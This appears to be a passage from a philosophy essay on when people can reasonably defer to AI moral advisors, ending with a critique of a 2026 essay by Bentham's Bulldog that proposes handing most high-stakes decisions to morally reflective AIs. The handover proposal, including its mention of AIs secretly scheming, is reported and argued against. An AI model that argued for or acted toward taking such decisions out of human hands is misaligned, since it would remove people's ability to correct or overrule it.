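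The surgeon may defer if the hospital has tested the system on similar patients and she accepts its standard of idealisation. She should first briefly consider whether she knows anything the system wasn't given, such as that A's brother has offered a kidney. If the system predicts something close to a tie, she risks little by following it, because the patients have almost equal claims by her own corrected weights. If nobody has tested the system, urgency alone is a poor reason to prefer it to her own judgement or the hospital's usual rule.

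Eleanor would be unreasonable to accept the verdict and stop thinking about the question, because she has time, the question is controversial, and nobody has tested the AI on it. Giving up meat in the meantime is still sensible, since she would lose little by it and it protects her against a serious mistake.

Miriam has much less reason to comply. Her commitment supports many of her other beliefs and friendships, and the AI may have based its prediction on experiences that would alter her values. But she shouldn't ignore the prediction. It is some evidence that there are facts or arguments she hasn't met, so she should ask what they are. If the AI can point to a historical claim she has got wrong, she can look it up, and her question becomes more like an ordinary derivative one.

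That doesn't mean that every central commitment deserves the same protection. Imagine a father who has refused to speak to his daughter since she married outside the family's religion. If an AI told him that his idealised self would give up this principle, he would have good reason to phone her that day, even before he understood why. His principle is hurting someone, and he could stop acting on it without much risk. Miriam's pacifism, by contrast, stops her from taking part in killing. (Critics of pacifism would reply that it also leaves victims of aggression undefended, so neither of her options is entirely safe.)

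The residents of the care home haven't deferred to anyone. The manager has deferred on their behalf, and they have had no chance to question the linking premise or the standard of idealisation. A prediction that people would consent under better conditions isn't consent, just as a forecast that someone will buy a car doesn't entitle the dealer to charge her for it. The manager also has an easy alternative. If she thinks that information about farming would change the residents' minds, she can give them the information and ask again. (She might still argue that serving meat is wrong whatever the residents think, but then she should defend that claim and not attribute it to them.)

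Institutions sometimes have to set rules that people disagree about, such as how a health service allocates kidneys. Predictions of what the public would think on reflection could help them write these rules, but the institutions should publish the standard behind the predictions, give reasons that others can dispute, and allow the rules to change.

### Advisors that question, inspire or give verdicts

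In all four cases, the AI gives a verdict and somebody has to decide what to do with it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) favour a different design in *Rage against the authority machines*, which applies Hills's distinction between transmission and propagation to artificial moral advisors. They want "inspiration machines" that would help users see an answer for themselves, much as someone might point at the window instead of saying that it is raining.

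Their reason is that they want advisors to enhance people morally, which on their definition requires improving a person's motivation to act well. Someone who merely follows an AI's instructions may do the right thing, but she will go back to her old habits if she loses access to the AI, and she may lose moral skill while she relies on it.

Inspiration also depends less on the reliability of the source. In one of their examples, two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke in which one accuses the other of botching the statistics in a paper. Sonja hears the joke, thinks back over her draft and realises that she has made a mistake, which Rahij knew nothing about. An AI's remark about pigs could help Eleanor in the same way, even if the system predicts her idealised judgement poorly. She would still need to check any facts in the remark.

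Some inspiring advisors would supply new ideas. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention research in which professional Go players improved after observing how an AI played. Following Lara and Deckers, they favour the Socratic kind, which would mainly ask questions. Such an advisor might remind Eleanor that she refuses to buy eggs from caged hens and ask whether she sees any difference between hens and pigs, without giving her a verdict to defer to.

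This would suit Eleanor and Miriam, but it is no use to a surgeon with a few minutes to choose. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that people can learn from inspiration only as far as their patience, knowledge and abilities allow, and at 3 a.m. she can't learn much this way. A verdict unaffected by her liking for patient A would help her more.

Questions can steer people too. If an advisor often asked about the suffering of pigs and never about farmers' livelihoods, it would push users towards one conclusion without stating it. Users might find this harder to notice than a plain recommendation, and would probably think they had reached the conclusion themselves.

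A designer could vary the format with the situation. The surgeon's system could record her choice, then show its verdict and the features behind it, and book a review for the next day. Eleanor's system could start with questions and facts, and show a prediction only after she had written down her answer. It could then show how the prediction varies between procedures, so that she could use the prediction to test her view rather than replace it.

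### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, proposes deference on a much larger scale. The essay proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in place of people, and that these AIs should change their values in response to moral arguments instead of preserving the values of the 21st century.

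The essay gives three reasons for handing decisions over to AIs. Designers could make AIs more compassionate and scrupulous than evolution has made people. Superintelligent AIs would be better at hard factual questions, such as how to manage threats from new technology. And they could decide quickly enough to keep up with technological change.

The case for *reflective* AIs is that moral mistakes could waste most of the future's value. Totalism, for example, judges a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. A totalist might think that the best world according to a critical-level theory has only about 1 per cent of the value it could have had, and a critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world is actively bad. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will answer such questions correctly,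 or that they would act on the answers if an AI told them.

If there are no moral facts, the AIs would follow a compromise between the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose 50 per cent of people would become totalists, 30 per cent would hold that only effects on particular people matter, and 20 per cent would accept critical-level theories. The AIs would then decide as if these theories had seats in a parliament in those proportions. In effect, they would predict the idealised moral judgements of all of humanity and have the power to carry out the resulting verdicts. The essay also relies on a version of the linking premise, since it claims that people have a reason to bring something about if they would want to after becoming wiser and more reflective.

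Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power to AIs only if there were strong evidence that they weren't secretly scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions they face, and remain willing to change their values. They should have done well at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company, and there should be a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI.

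An obvious objection is that the plan would disenfranchise people. The essay replies that the default future might disenfranchise far more beings, because there could be enormous numbers of digital minds without rights. It adds that people could keep control of nearby resources, and that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. Another objection is that the AIs might pursue values that seem alien to us. The essay replies that human values will change greatly anyway, and that people could make a deal in which current values govern nearby space while AIs pursue the greatest value elsewhere.

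These replies have some force against anyone who assumes that people would otherwise govern the future well. But the proposal meets few of the conditions that make the surgeon's deference reasonable. The questions are foundational. The decision affects everyone, including people who never agreed to it, and might be impossible to reverse once AIs controlled the legal system. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to voters giving power to politicians in a representative democracy, but voters can remove politicians at the next election.

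The proposed tests wouldn't provide a good enough track record either. Running a company well is weak evidence that an AI understands population ethics. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, which would help with arguments that philosophers can follow. But it also calls for AIs to sometimes reach views that people don't hold, and human experts would find it hardest to tell insight from error in those views.

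The argument from speed is the strongest, because it resembles the surgeon's case. If a threat developed faster than people could respond, letting an AI decide might be the only alternative to doing nothing. That would justify delegating particular emergency decisions, within limits people set beforehand and with a review afterwards. Population ethics has no comparable deadline, so the argument wouldn't justify letting AIs settle it.

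Bentham's Bulldog argues that handing over power only has to be better than what would otherwise happen, and guesses that a world without moral guidance would have less than 10 per cent of the value of a good compromise. If that guess is right, even a risky handover could be worth it. But people could instead stay in charge and use AIs as advisors for much longer than the consultation period the essay recommends. To justify ending that period, they would need evidence that the AIs' moral judgement was better than their own, and they would have to gather most of it while they could still overrule the AIs.
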